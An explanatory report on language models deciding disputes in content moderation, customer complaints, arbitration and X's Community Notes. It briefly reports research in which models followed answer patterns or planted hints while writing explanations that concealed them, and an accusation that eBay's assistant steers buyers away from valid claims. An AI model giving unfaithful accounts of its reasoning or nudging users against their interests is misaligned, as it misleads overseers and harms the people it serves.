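# Language models as judges of human disputes: moderation, customer complaints and arbitration

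## What it means for a language model to decide a dispute

Adjudication means deciding between parties who disagree by applying a standard to their accounts and evidence. Courts, arbitrators and complaints departments do this, as do the staff who rule on whether a social media post broke a platform's rules. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. In this report, an LLM judge is an LLM that someone has asked for a verdict on what other people have said or done.

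Suppose a woman buys an $80 ceramic lamp from a small seller on an online marketplace. She wants a refund, writing that the lamp arrived with a crack through the base, and attaches a photograph. The seller doesn't want to refund her. He replies that the lamp was intact when he packed it, and attaches a photograph from before he closed the box.

In a dispute over a marketplace refund, the parties are the buyer and the seller. Each gives an account of what happened and offers evidence for it, such as photographs or perhaps the carrier's tracking record. The standard is the marketplace's returns policy. Whoever decides the case gives a verdict on who is right and usually a remedy, which here is a refund or no refund. The loser may also be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

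### What sets adjudication apart

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that courts and arbitration boards are distinctive because they assure the people affected an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. He started from this opportunity rather than from the judge, because people also expect a livestock-fair judge or a baseball umpire to be impartial, yet neither has to hear anybody out before ruling. For Fuller, the need for impartiality follows from the opportunity to argue, since arguing before someone who has already taken sides is pointless.

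Fuller also drew on the logician Frege, who had used the words "I accuse" to show how much a simple expression can presuppose. An accusation needs an accuser, an accused, someone to hear it, an act, and a principle by which to condemn the act. The principle turns a request into a claim. A buyer who says "Give me my $80" could be pleading for kindness, but if she says "I have a right to my $80", she commits herself to some rule that others can use to test her demand.

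Lawyers call the duty to hear both sides *audi alteram partem*. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for it: each party is owed a hearing, and a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. They add that the hearing must be able to affect the decision. A judge whom no argument can persuade has not really heard the parties, though one who always sides with the better advocate is no use either.

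Mediation differs from deciding a dispute because a mediator only helps the parties reach their own settlement. The seller might offer half the price and the buyer might accept, without anyone deciding who was right. Some disputes suit mediation better than a ruling. Fuller's example is a will that left a mixed collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it gets the Renoir, so there is no single issue to argue over. Fuller thought any judge hearing the case would feel tempted to mediate.

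Advice to one person is harder to distinguish from adjudication, because it can be phrased as a verdict. If the buyer describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks whether she is in the right, she may well get a yes or a no, but the seller has had no say. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), which studies people who ask an online forum to judge their conflicts, notes that they often leave out context and so tell a story that favours them. A human friend might ask what the seller said, but the models tested in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had only the narrator's account. Much of the research on LLM judges uses such one-sided stories, so it is better evidence about giving advice than about deciding a dispute after hearing both parties.

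Labelling means sorting an item into a category, such as spam or hate speech. A program that labels a million posts an hour is more like a livestock judge than a court, because nobody argues before it. A label becomes part of an adjudication when somebody contests it, or when it settles a dispute between the person who posted and the person who complained. Much content moderation therefore becomes adjudication under Fuller's test only when someone appeals.

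### How a model produces a verdict

A language model decides a dispute by generating text in response to a prompt, which typically contains the rule, the case and a list of permitted answers. In a dispute over a refund for a lamp, the prompt might include the returns policy, the messages from the customer and the seller, descriptions of the photographs, and an instruction to answer "refund" or "no refund" and give reasons. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the operator allows some randomness in the choice, the same prompt can produce "refund" on one run and "no refund" on the next.

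Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 stories from the forum and asked for one of five verdicts (narrator at fault, other person at fault, everyone, no one, or no verdict) and a paragraph of explanation. When they gave the models stories without instructions, the models wrote ordinary advice, and someone had to work out which verdict, if any, the advice amounted to. Two people who did this for 100 replies chose the same verdict 66.1 percent of the time, and agreed 88.7 percent of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. So the verdict can be partly a matter of interpretation unless the operator requires the model to choose one.

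The model's stated reasons need more caution. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main set-up, the model gave its label before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the label. Asking for the reasoning first, a technique known as chain-of-thought, lets the written steps influence the answer but does not guarantee that they decided it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. They review many cases where models fall short. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. Two early models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers put an answer in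 the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

Those models are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), research has found that models that reason at length before answering are more faithful than other models "but far from perfect".

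In the lamp dispute, then, the model might write a paragraph about the buyer's photograph when its verdict actually depended on whose message came first, or on the seller's better spelling. The paragraph is still useful, because anyone can check whether the policy contains the clause the model cites and whether that clause covers the case. This tests the decision's justification, which is what Fuller had in mind when he wrote that a decision born of reasoned argument must itself "meet the test of reason". Finding out what caused the decision takes experiments, such as swapping the order of the messages or correcting the spelling to see whether the verdict changes.

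### Advising, drafting and deciding

How much this matters depends on how the output is used. A model can advise a person who makes the decision. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for car-insurance and domain-name disputes. The system identifies the facts, the points of disagreement and the arguments, and suggests a resolution to a human judge. A model can also draft the decision for a person to approve, change or reject. Or it can decide the dispute itself, so that its output takes effect unless somebody objects.

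The main uses fall at different points on this scale.

- **Moderation** has moved furthest towards deciding: heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, though people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).
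- **Community Notes**, the feature on X that attaches short corrections to misleading posts, uses models to draft: AI accounts write some of the notes, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes, and X displays a note only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.
- **Customer disputes** run from something like advice, as with an eBay assistant that Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, accuses of nudging buyers away from "not as described" claims, to the agents in PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).
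- **Arbitration**, in which a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling called an award, mostly sits at drafting: under the scheme in American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, a human arbitrator revises and issues what the AI proposes.

A language model can decide a dispute even when its role is only to draft or advise. If an arbitrator signs every draft without reading it, the model is deciding the cases, regardless of the scheme's rules. If an assistant persuades the buyer of a cracked lamp to file her complaint as a change of mind, she may lose her protection before anyone has looked at the crack.

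### Fact, rule and blame

"Who is right about the lamp?" bundles together several questions, and they differ in whether an answer exists that anyone could check.

Whether the lamp was cracked when the buyer opened the box is a question of fact, with a true answer even if nobody can now recover it. Better evidence, such as a video of the unpacking or a damage report from the carrier, would help settle it. The buyer and seller may both be telling the truth, since the carrier could have dropped the lamp in transit. A judge would therefore be wrong to assume that one of them is lying.

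If the carrier did drop the item, the rules determine who bears the loss, and one can often look them up. If the policy promises a refund for any item that arrives damaged, the buyer wins once she shows that it arrived cracked, however carefully the seller packed it. But if the policy protects sellers who packed "adequately", and the seller used a single layer of bubble wrap, sensible people could disagree about whether he is protected. Such cases are common in law. To find questions on which competent experts disagree, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented.

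A further question is who was to blame, including whether the seller was careless and whether the buyer was unfair if she called him a fraud in her first message. We can find out what most people think about this, but there is no record that would show most people to be wrong. The marketplace may not need an answer, since it can order a refund without finding anybody at fault, but forum users who ask whether they behaved badly are asking mainly about blame.

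### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answers, so measuring it requires an answer key, which researchers call ground truth. Researchers can, with effort, get a key for some questions of fact and plain questions of rule, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that correctness is "undefined" for blame. Suttle and Lillis accept that the split appeals they studied have no ground truth either. Each appeal ended in a binding judgment, but a majority decision doesn't make the dissenting judges incompetent. When there is no ground truth, researchers use substitutes for it.

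**Crowd verdicts** are the most common for questions of blame. Most come from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum behind the stories above, where people recount a conflict and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. According to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), the forum waits 18 hours, adds up the upvotes on the comments with each label, and announces the label with the most. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) turned the forum into *Scruples*, a dataset of about 32,000 anecdotes with some 625,000 individual judgments. In the portion they analysed, 54.4 percent of judgments blamed the other person and 29.8 percent blamed the author; the rest blamed everybody or nobody, or asked for more information. A program that always answered "the other person" would therefore match more than half of those judgments.

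Lourie and colleagues also found that people were divided over many of the stories, which limits the score any judge can reach. If 60 people in 100 would blame the lamp's seller, a judge that knew this and always answered "seller" would still disagree with the other 40. The researchers therefore asked models to predict how opinion splits, and worked out a way to estimate the highest possible score.

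The verdict also depends on who is in the crowd and how their votes are counted. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, calls Reddit's verdicts an "imperfect proxy" that may reflect the viewpoints of Reddit's users. *Are You the A-hole?* objects that counting upvotes treats popularity as correctness. When the study gave more weight to better-argued comments, the results often overturned the majority verdict, most often by shifting blame onto the person telling the story. That weighting is also a choice, and it produced a different answer key from the same comments.

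Organisations with rules and trained staff use **expert labels** instead of the crowd's. Meta compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it deploys them. This is sensible, but it makes claims about error rates hard to interpret without knowing whose label counted as correct. For example, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans.

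Experts can also find two answers reasonable, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", when the form lets them record only one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of a judge. (Their judges are models that grade the output of other AI systems, which is what engineers usually mean by "LLM-as-a-judge".) People and models may choose differently between two reasonable answers, so a model can score badly even if it accepts the same answers as the raters when allowed to give more than one. In their test with five commercial models, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for this.

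**Consistency** can be measured without knowing the correct verdicts. The researcher gives the model the same case again, or changes a detail that should not matter, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each story three times without changes, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1 percent of stories, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6 percent. A high figure proves little about quality, since a judge that always found for the seller would score 100 percent. A low figure is more informative, because if the policy either entitles the buyer to her $80 or does not, at least one of two opposite verdicts on the same papers must be wrong.

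## How language models decide moderation cases

In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of online platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission. A language model that moderates posts therefore usually applies a company's rules rather than the law.

### From a report to a notice

Suppose Priya posts a comment in a neighbourhood group on a social network. The comment gives the home address of Owen, another member, and urges everyone to go round and tell him what they think of him. Owen reports it.

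Some cases begin with a user's report, like Owen's, and TikTok states that it reviews a video when users report it. More often, software flags the post first. Grover (2025) wrote in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines* that automation identified and took down over 85 percent of the content TikTok removed for breaking its rules, and that 99 percent of that content came down before anybody reported it. A case that software starts becomes a dispute only if the post's author appeals.

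Next, the platform's software gathers the material for the model. This might be Priya's comment alone, or it might include the messages above it, any images, and her record of earlier violations. The model cannot take account of anything the software leaves out.

The software combines this material with the written policy in a prompt. TikTok's rule on harassment, for example, bans behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxes anyone", according to a public record of one removal (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. The prompt asks for a label, such as "violation" or "no violation", and perhaps for the clause that the comment breaks.

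Many systems also attach a confidence score to the label. The operator can use the probability the model assigns to that label or prompt the model to output a score. Either way, the score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the posts labeled as violations with 90 percent confidence are violations.

The company then sets thresholds. To use invented numbers, it might remove a comment automatically above 95 percent, send anything between 60 and 95 percent to a person, and leave the rest up. Lower thresholds catch more abuse but also flag more harmless posts. A threshold that suits one model can be quite wrong for another, because models err in different directions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of mostly small models, found that Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything, while gpt-5.4-mini left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged.

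Running a large model on every message is expensive, so some companies screen messages with cheaper models first. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes such a system at the delivery company DoorDash, which handles millions of chat messages a day. Fast internal models filter out the obvious cases, and an LLM scores the ones that need more judgement.

Finally, the platform decides the penalty and issues a notice. It might remove Priya's comment, show it to fewer people, or suspend her account if she has done this before. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the company must also file a statement of reasons in a public database. In the TikTok record, from May 2026, the company states that it detected the violation and made the decision by automated means. It gives the text of the harassment rule as its explanation, so a reader can't learn what the user did wrong.

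A language model could write something more specific. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations as a potential benefit of the technology. As with any reasons a model gives, Priya could check them against the rule but couldn't be sure that they produced the label.

### Rules in place of examples

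Older moderation systems are classifiers, programs that learn to sort posts by being trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled. The classifier picks up whatever patterns separate the posts that reviewers removed from the posts they left alone, without ever being given the rule. If the company decides to allow a slur when people use it about themselves, staff have to label new examples and train the classifier again. With a language model, they can edit the policy in the prompt instead.

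Some newer products aim to combine the speed of a classifier with the flexibility of an LLM. *New AI Decision Models May Change Content Moderation* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model from the company Musubi. Musubi designed it to apply a plain-English policy to a message in under 50 milliseconds, with no retraining when the policy changes. The model returns only a yes or no on whether the message belongs in a category, which makes it cheap to run but means it can't give Priya a reason.

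Meta's language models differ less from classifiers than they might seem to, because they also learned from examples. According to heise online, their training data included earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals. If those reviewers were too strict with one dialect, for example, the models could learn to be too strict with it as well, regardless of the written policy. An operator can also explain a policy through examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses posts from the social network Bluesky to compare that approach with written instructions.

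In 2024, Kolla, Salunkhe and Chandrasekharan asked in the subtitle of their paper *LLM-Mod* whether language models could assist content moderation. That question is now out of date, because the largest social media company uses them for much more than assistance.

### What the platforms disclose

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been the most open about using LLMs to decide cases. In May 2025, the public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted a Meta report that described LLMs as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta was also using them to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, so reviewers could focus on the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) added that in one test the latest models outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities.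 In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce such systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors.

Language models have replaced half of the human review requests at Meta, according to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that figure to 2025 and reports that Meta plans to replace more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The figure is a share of the work that used to go to people, not of all moderation decisions, because Meta was already using older automated systems alongside its reviewers.

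People at Meta still write the policies and evaluate the models. Meta also reserves "high-risk and high-impact decisions" for them, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but it doesn't promise that a person will decide an appeal over a single comment like Priya's.

TikTok publishes a more precise number, but it covers all automation, not only language models. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. An internal email that the Financial Times saw in August 2025, quoted in PYMNTS's *TikTok to Lay Off Content Moderators and Adopt AI-Powered Solutions*, linked staffing changes to "the enhancement of large language models". TikTok therefore probably uses language models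 somewhere in the process, but the share of cases is unknown.

For the other large platforms, even the overall share of automated decisions is hard to determine. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports that eight platforms, including X, YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, filed for the second half of 2025 against the 630 million statements of reasons the platforms had sent to the EU's database. Every platform's data had problems, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database entries. Earlier research that they cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but described the actions as not fully automated in the database.

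### Accuracy against human moderators

Meta's tests are the most favourable evidence. Its language models made 13 percent fewer errors than humans and found 10 percent more violations, according to the Financial Times report. These figures are relative, so if human reviewers misjudged 100 posts in a batch, the models would misjudge 87. The reports don't give the total number of posts reviewed, so readers can't tell whether the models' error rate is low. Meta claims a much larger gain on adult sexual solicitation, where it says its AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

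These gains may well be real, but the results Meta announced in March 2026 concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. In such cases the main question is often factual, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names. None of the results concerns harassment between users, so they are little evidence of how the models would handle Priya and Owen's case.

Meta also publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct, which doesn't account for abuse that stayed up. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. These figures cover all enforcement, by people and all software, so we can't tell how much of Instagram's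 improvement came from language models.

The same report credits LLMs with a drop in adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the drop could come from a change in measurement, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that Meta was starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this.

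TikTok's figures look even better. Social Media Today quotes its claim that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", but it is unclear from the claim who confirmed them or how. TikTok also says it restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a wrongly removed video may stay down if nobody challenges it.

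Researchers outside the platforms have been less impressed, though they have mostly tested small models or ones that newer versions have since replaced. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models that process both text and images with human reviewers on brand safety, which means deciding whether content is fit to appear beside advertisements. The humans had higher F1 scores in every category. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of actual violations that the judge catches:

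F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that removes everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 suffers accordingly.

Specialised training can help. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) adapted Microsoft's small Phi-4 model to moderation and reached an F1 of 0.89, averaged across the labels, against 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard. The adapted model had an advantage because it was trained on labelled posts from the same collection as the benchmark.

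*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages without giving it any worked examples. In every language, fully automated moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech.

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the posts it flags, partly because abuse is rare. For the Bluesky benchmark, two researchers labelled every post by hand and a third settled their disagreements. They judged only 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts unsafe. At that rate, 10,000 posts would include about 270 unsafe ones and 9,730 harmless ones. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of the unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag 243 unsafe posts and about 487 harmless ones, so about two out of three flags will be mistakes. Raising the threshold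 for flagging reduces those mistakes but lets more abuse through.

Bluesky's existing moderation, which combines people and AI, made errors of both kinds. The researchers judged 83.7 percent of the posts it had acted on to be unsafe and the rest, about one in six, to be fine. The first two researchers agreed closely but not perfectly (0.813 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so a few of those apparent mistakes may be arguable.

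### When both users break a rule

Priya's comment looks different when read with the rest of the thread. The group had been arguing about a cycle lane, and Owen had written that Priya was "too stupid to read a map". Her full reply was "'Too stupid to read a map', says the man at 14 Mill Lane. Go round and tell him what you think of him."

Owen and Priya both broke TikTok's harassment rule. Owen humiliated Priya, and she doxed him in response. His insult doesn't excuse her, since the rule also covers "retaliatory harassment" and exempts only counterspeech that doesn't harass anyone. A sensible moderator would find two violations and probably punish Priya more heavily, because she might have sent angry strangers to Owen's door.

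But only Owen filed a report. If the system judges one reported message at a time, Priya gets a penalty and Owen gets none. That would be unfair to Priya, even though the model judged her message correctly. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, because Owen's message still wouldn't be in the prompt.

Priya's message is also easier to misread on its own. It opens with an insult, but she is quoting Owen. If she had written only "'Too stupid to read a map': this is how Owen talks to people", she would have been complaining about abuse, and a model that took the insult as hers would have punished the victim. Irony causes similar trouble, since "Charming as ever, Owen" looks like a compliment to a reader who doesn't know what Owen has just said. The Oversight Board warned in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its response to Meta's plans, that AI systems "still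 struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language".

Giving the model the whole thread would help with quotation and with some irony. It wouldn't show what happened elsewhere. Owen might have been sending Priya abusive private messages for a month, or the two might be old friends who insult each other every day. An earlier paper, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, recommends letting people explain the context when they appeal, for instance that a post was satire or condemned what it quoted. In a quarrel, the other person would also need a chance to explain.

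The wording of the question matters too. If the prompt asks whether Owen or Priya is at fault and allows only one name, the model can't give the right answer. It would be better to show the model the thread, ask about each message separately, and decide the penalties only once it is clear who did what and who started it.

### The case for automation and the case against

Speed is the most obvious advantage, since removing a post does little good after most of its readers have seen it. The hate speech study simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they drew in their first ten minutes, and human moderators reviewed the tweets at the top of the list. The researchers estimated that this could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets, at a cost below the maximum fines regulators can impose. This is good evidence for using models to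 choose what people review first, but not for letting models decide the cases.

One argument for using language models is consistency, since one model can apply the same written policy to every post, while thousands of reviewers will interpret it differently. Human standards also change over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported more nudity and violent content on its platforms, and attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that had affected how they labelled the samples. Testing is needed to establish whether a model is more consistent.

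Sparing moderators from disturbing material is perhaps the best argument for using language models, because it holds even if a model is no more accurate than a person. The Oversight Board mentions the psychological harm that some material does to reviewers, and Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content.

Platforms still remove a large amount of content by mistake. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new posts and other pieces of content each quarter, and says it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of them. That could still mean up to 100 million wrong removals for every hundred billion pieces. If TikTok's 97.6 percent accuracy also held for its automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of them were wrong. Users get some mistakes reversed, and platforms have overturned 30 percent of the decisions appealed through their own complaint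 systems under the DSA.

Automated moderation can also make many errors at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". Meta didn't attribute the bug to a language model, but any central system carries the same risk. A bad edit to a policy prompt could affect every user the same afternoon, not just the cases in one careless reviewer's queue. One Meta insider told the Financial Times that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, and that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

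Language models may also lack local knowledge. Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, where its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. This helps people whose languages had little moderation before, but covering a language doesn't mean moderating it accurately. In the hate speech simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) argues that Meta's job cuts in May 2026, which included staff who worked on platform safety, will do the most damage in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline. APC, a network of digital rights groups, bases this on Meta's past failures rather than on tests of the new models. The Oversight Board, which has had early, confidential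 access to Meta's system, asked in October 2026 for research on how well language models moderate in languages with little training data.

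## Community Notes: AI-written notes and human ratings

On X, users rather than the company decide whether a misleading post gets a public correction. They do this by proposing and rating Community Notes. When the programme began in January 2021, people wrote all the notes. AI systems have also written some since September 2025, but only people rate the notes.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued that models could take over much of the research and writing of notes as long as people remained "the ultimate evaluator and arbiter of what is helpful". They reasoned that readers trust a note because of who evaluated it, not who drafted it. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X.

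### How ratings decide what appears

If a post claims that a mayor has cut the city's fire budget by 40 percent, a contributor who thinks this is wrong can propose a note. Other contributors can rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged the ratings, the political camp with more raters could get its own notes shown and keep everybody else's hidden.

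X uses a bridging algorithm instead, a scoring rule that favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater tendency reflects how generous this rater is. Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. Software picks the values that best reproduce the whole record of ratings. It has no information about how anyone votes, so it infers a rater's viewpoint from the notes that person liked before. In practice, negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The note's helpfulness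 is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X shows the note if that number is high enough.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the post about the mayor. Ninety of them lean left (viewpoint −1) and ten lean right (viewpoint +1). To simplify the arithmetic, assume the overall mean is 0.5 and every rater's tendency is zero.

Note A reads "The cut was 4 percent, and the mayor's enemies are lying again." All ninety left-leaning raters find it helpful, and all ten right-leaning raters find it unhelpful. Writing h for the note's helpfulness and v for its viewpoint, we need:

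- for raters on the left, 0.5 + h − v = 1
- for raters on the right, 0.5 + h + v = 0

Adding the two equations gives 1 + 2h = 1, so h is 0 and v is −0.5. Ninety percent of the note's raters approved of it, but its helpfulness score is zero because its slant explains all the ratings.

Note B reads, "The fire budget fell from $50 million to $48 million, or 4 percent, according to the city's accounts." On each side, 80 percent of raters find it helpful and the rest don't. For this note, v is 0 and h is 0.3. If the threshold were 0.25, X would show note B and not note A, even though more people found note A helpful.

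The real algorithm also pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero. It takes many ratings to overcome the pull, so a good note that few people rate will score badly.

A note that passes gets the status Currently Rated Helpful (CRH), and everyone on X can see it. A note that raters reject is Currently Rated Not Helpful (CRNH). All other notes stay at Needs More Ratings (NMR), either because hardly anyone has rated them or because their support comes from one political side. Most notes have this status, including 79.5 percent of human notes and 71.5 percent of AI notes in R Street Institute's count for September 2025 to March 2026. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one.

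### How an AI system becomes a writer

AI systems propose notes through the AI Note Writer API, which lets outside software fetch posts from X and submit notes on them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team that runs Community Notes, describes how the API works.

A new AI writer begins with practice notes that raters don't see. X checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must contain working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A small model called ClaimOpinion also estimates whether each note addresses the post's claim without giving opinions. On this score, at least 30 percent of the practice notes must be above the 20th percentile of notes that earned Currently Rated Helpful (CRH) status, and no more than 30 percent may be below the 5th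 percentile. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

X then offers the writer posts in four feeds. The smallest had about 428 posts a day in June 2026, and several users had explicitly asked Community Notes to look at each one. The largest had about 24,400, and a post could enter after a single weaker signal, such as one person asking Grok, X's AI assistant, whether the post was true. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten, but far fewer of them need a note. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds.

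X also limits how many notes a writer can submit each day, mainly according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (CRH − CRNH) / (CRH + CRNH + NMR)

If a writer has 200 recent notes, of which raters approved 30, rejected 10 and left 160 undecided, its hit rate is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percent, which allows 50 notes a day. With 50 approvals and 10 rejections, the hit rate would double to 20 percent and the limit would rise tenfold to 500, the maximum. The writer couldn't jump straight from 50 to 500, because X also caps the limit at five times a writer's recent daily output. A run of rejections can cut the limit to two notes a day.

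This standard is demanding. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, human writers average 10.4 percent rated helpful (CRH) and 9.0 percent rated not helpful (CRNH). The difference is a hit rate of 1.4 percent, which would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day, a quota that human writers don't face.

Under this formula, writers lose quota by taking on subjects where one side will reject any correction. An accurate note that splits raters along party lines will usually stay at Needs More Ratings (NMR), which adds to the denominator but not the numerator. So far this doesn't seem to have kept AI writers away from politics. R Street Institute found that 15.8 percent of AI-written political notes earned Currently Rated Helpful (CRH) status, compared with 5.7 percent of those written by people.

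### X's own AI writer

The biggest user of the API is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues' team built. It gets posts through the same channel as outside writers and faces the same quota and raters. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that X showed. Its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings.

It achieves this mostly by discarding posts and draft notes. In those four weeks the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. A model trained on past Community Notes data estimated which of them might receive a helpful note, and kept 116,649. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, researched these posts and drafted notes for 76,787 of them. Other models then predicted whether raters would approve each draft, compared it with 200 recent successes and failures, and checked screenshots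 of its sources. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved a note on 946 of them.

After submitting a note, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save raters' time, and it does. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29 percent went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17 percent for notes by the most successful human writers.

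Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 percent as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those posts might never have had a note without AI, which would be a clear gain, but people might have written notes on others if there had been no AI note.

By their figures, the number of notes reaching CRH status each day rose by 86 percent from September 2025 to September 2026. For every 100 such notes before AI writers arrived, there were therefore 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52 percent of them, everyone else produced about 89. Those 89 include notes by other AI writers, so human notes probably fell by more than a tenth. This is only an estimate, because the share and the growth figure come from different months, but it suggests that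 AI writing has mostly added notes and has displaced some human ones. R Street Institute saw no displacement, but its data ended in March 2026, when AI wrote only about an eighth of new notes.

The AI notes come from very few sources. Soon after the API opened, eight accounts were writing between 5 and 10 percent of the visible notes each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator attributed this influence to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". That description seems incomplete. X's own team probably ran some of the eight, because the Community Writer uses several accounts and produced just over half of the visible notes a month later.

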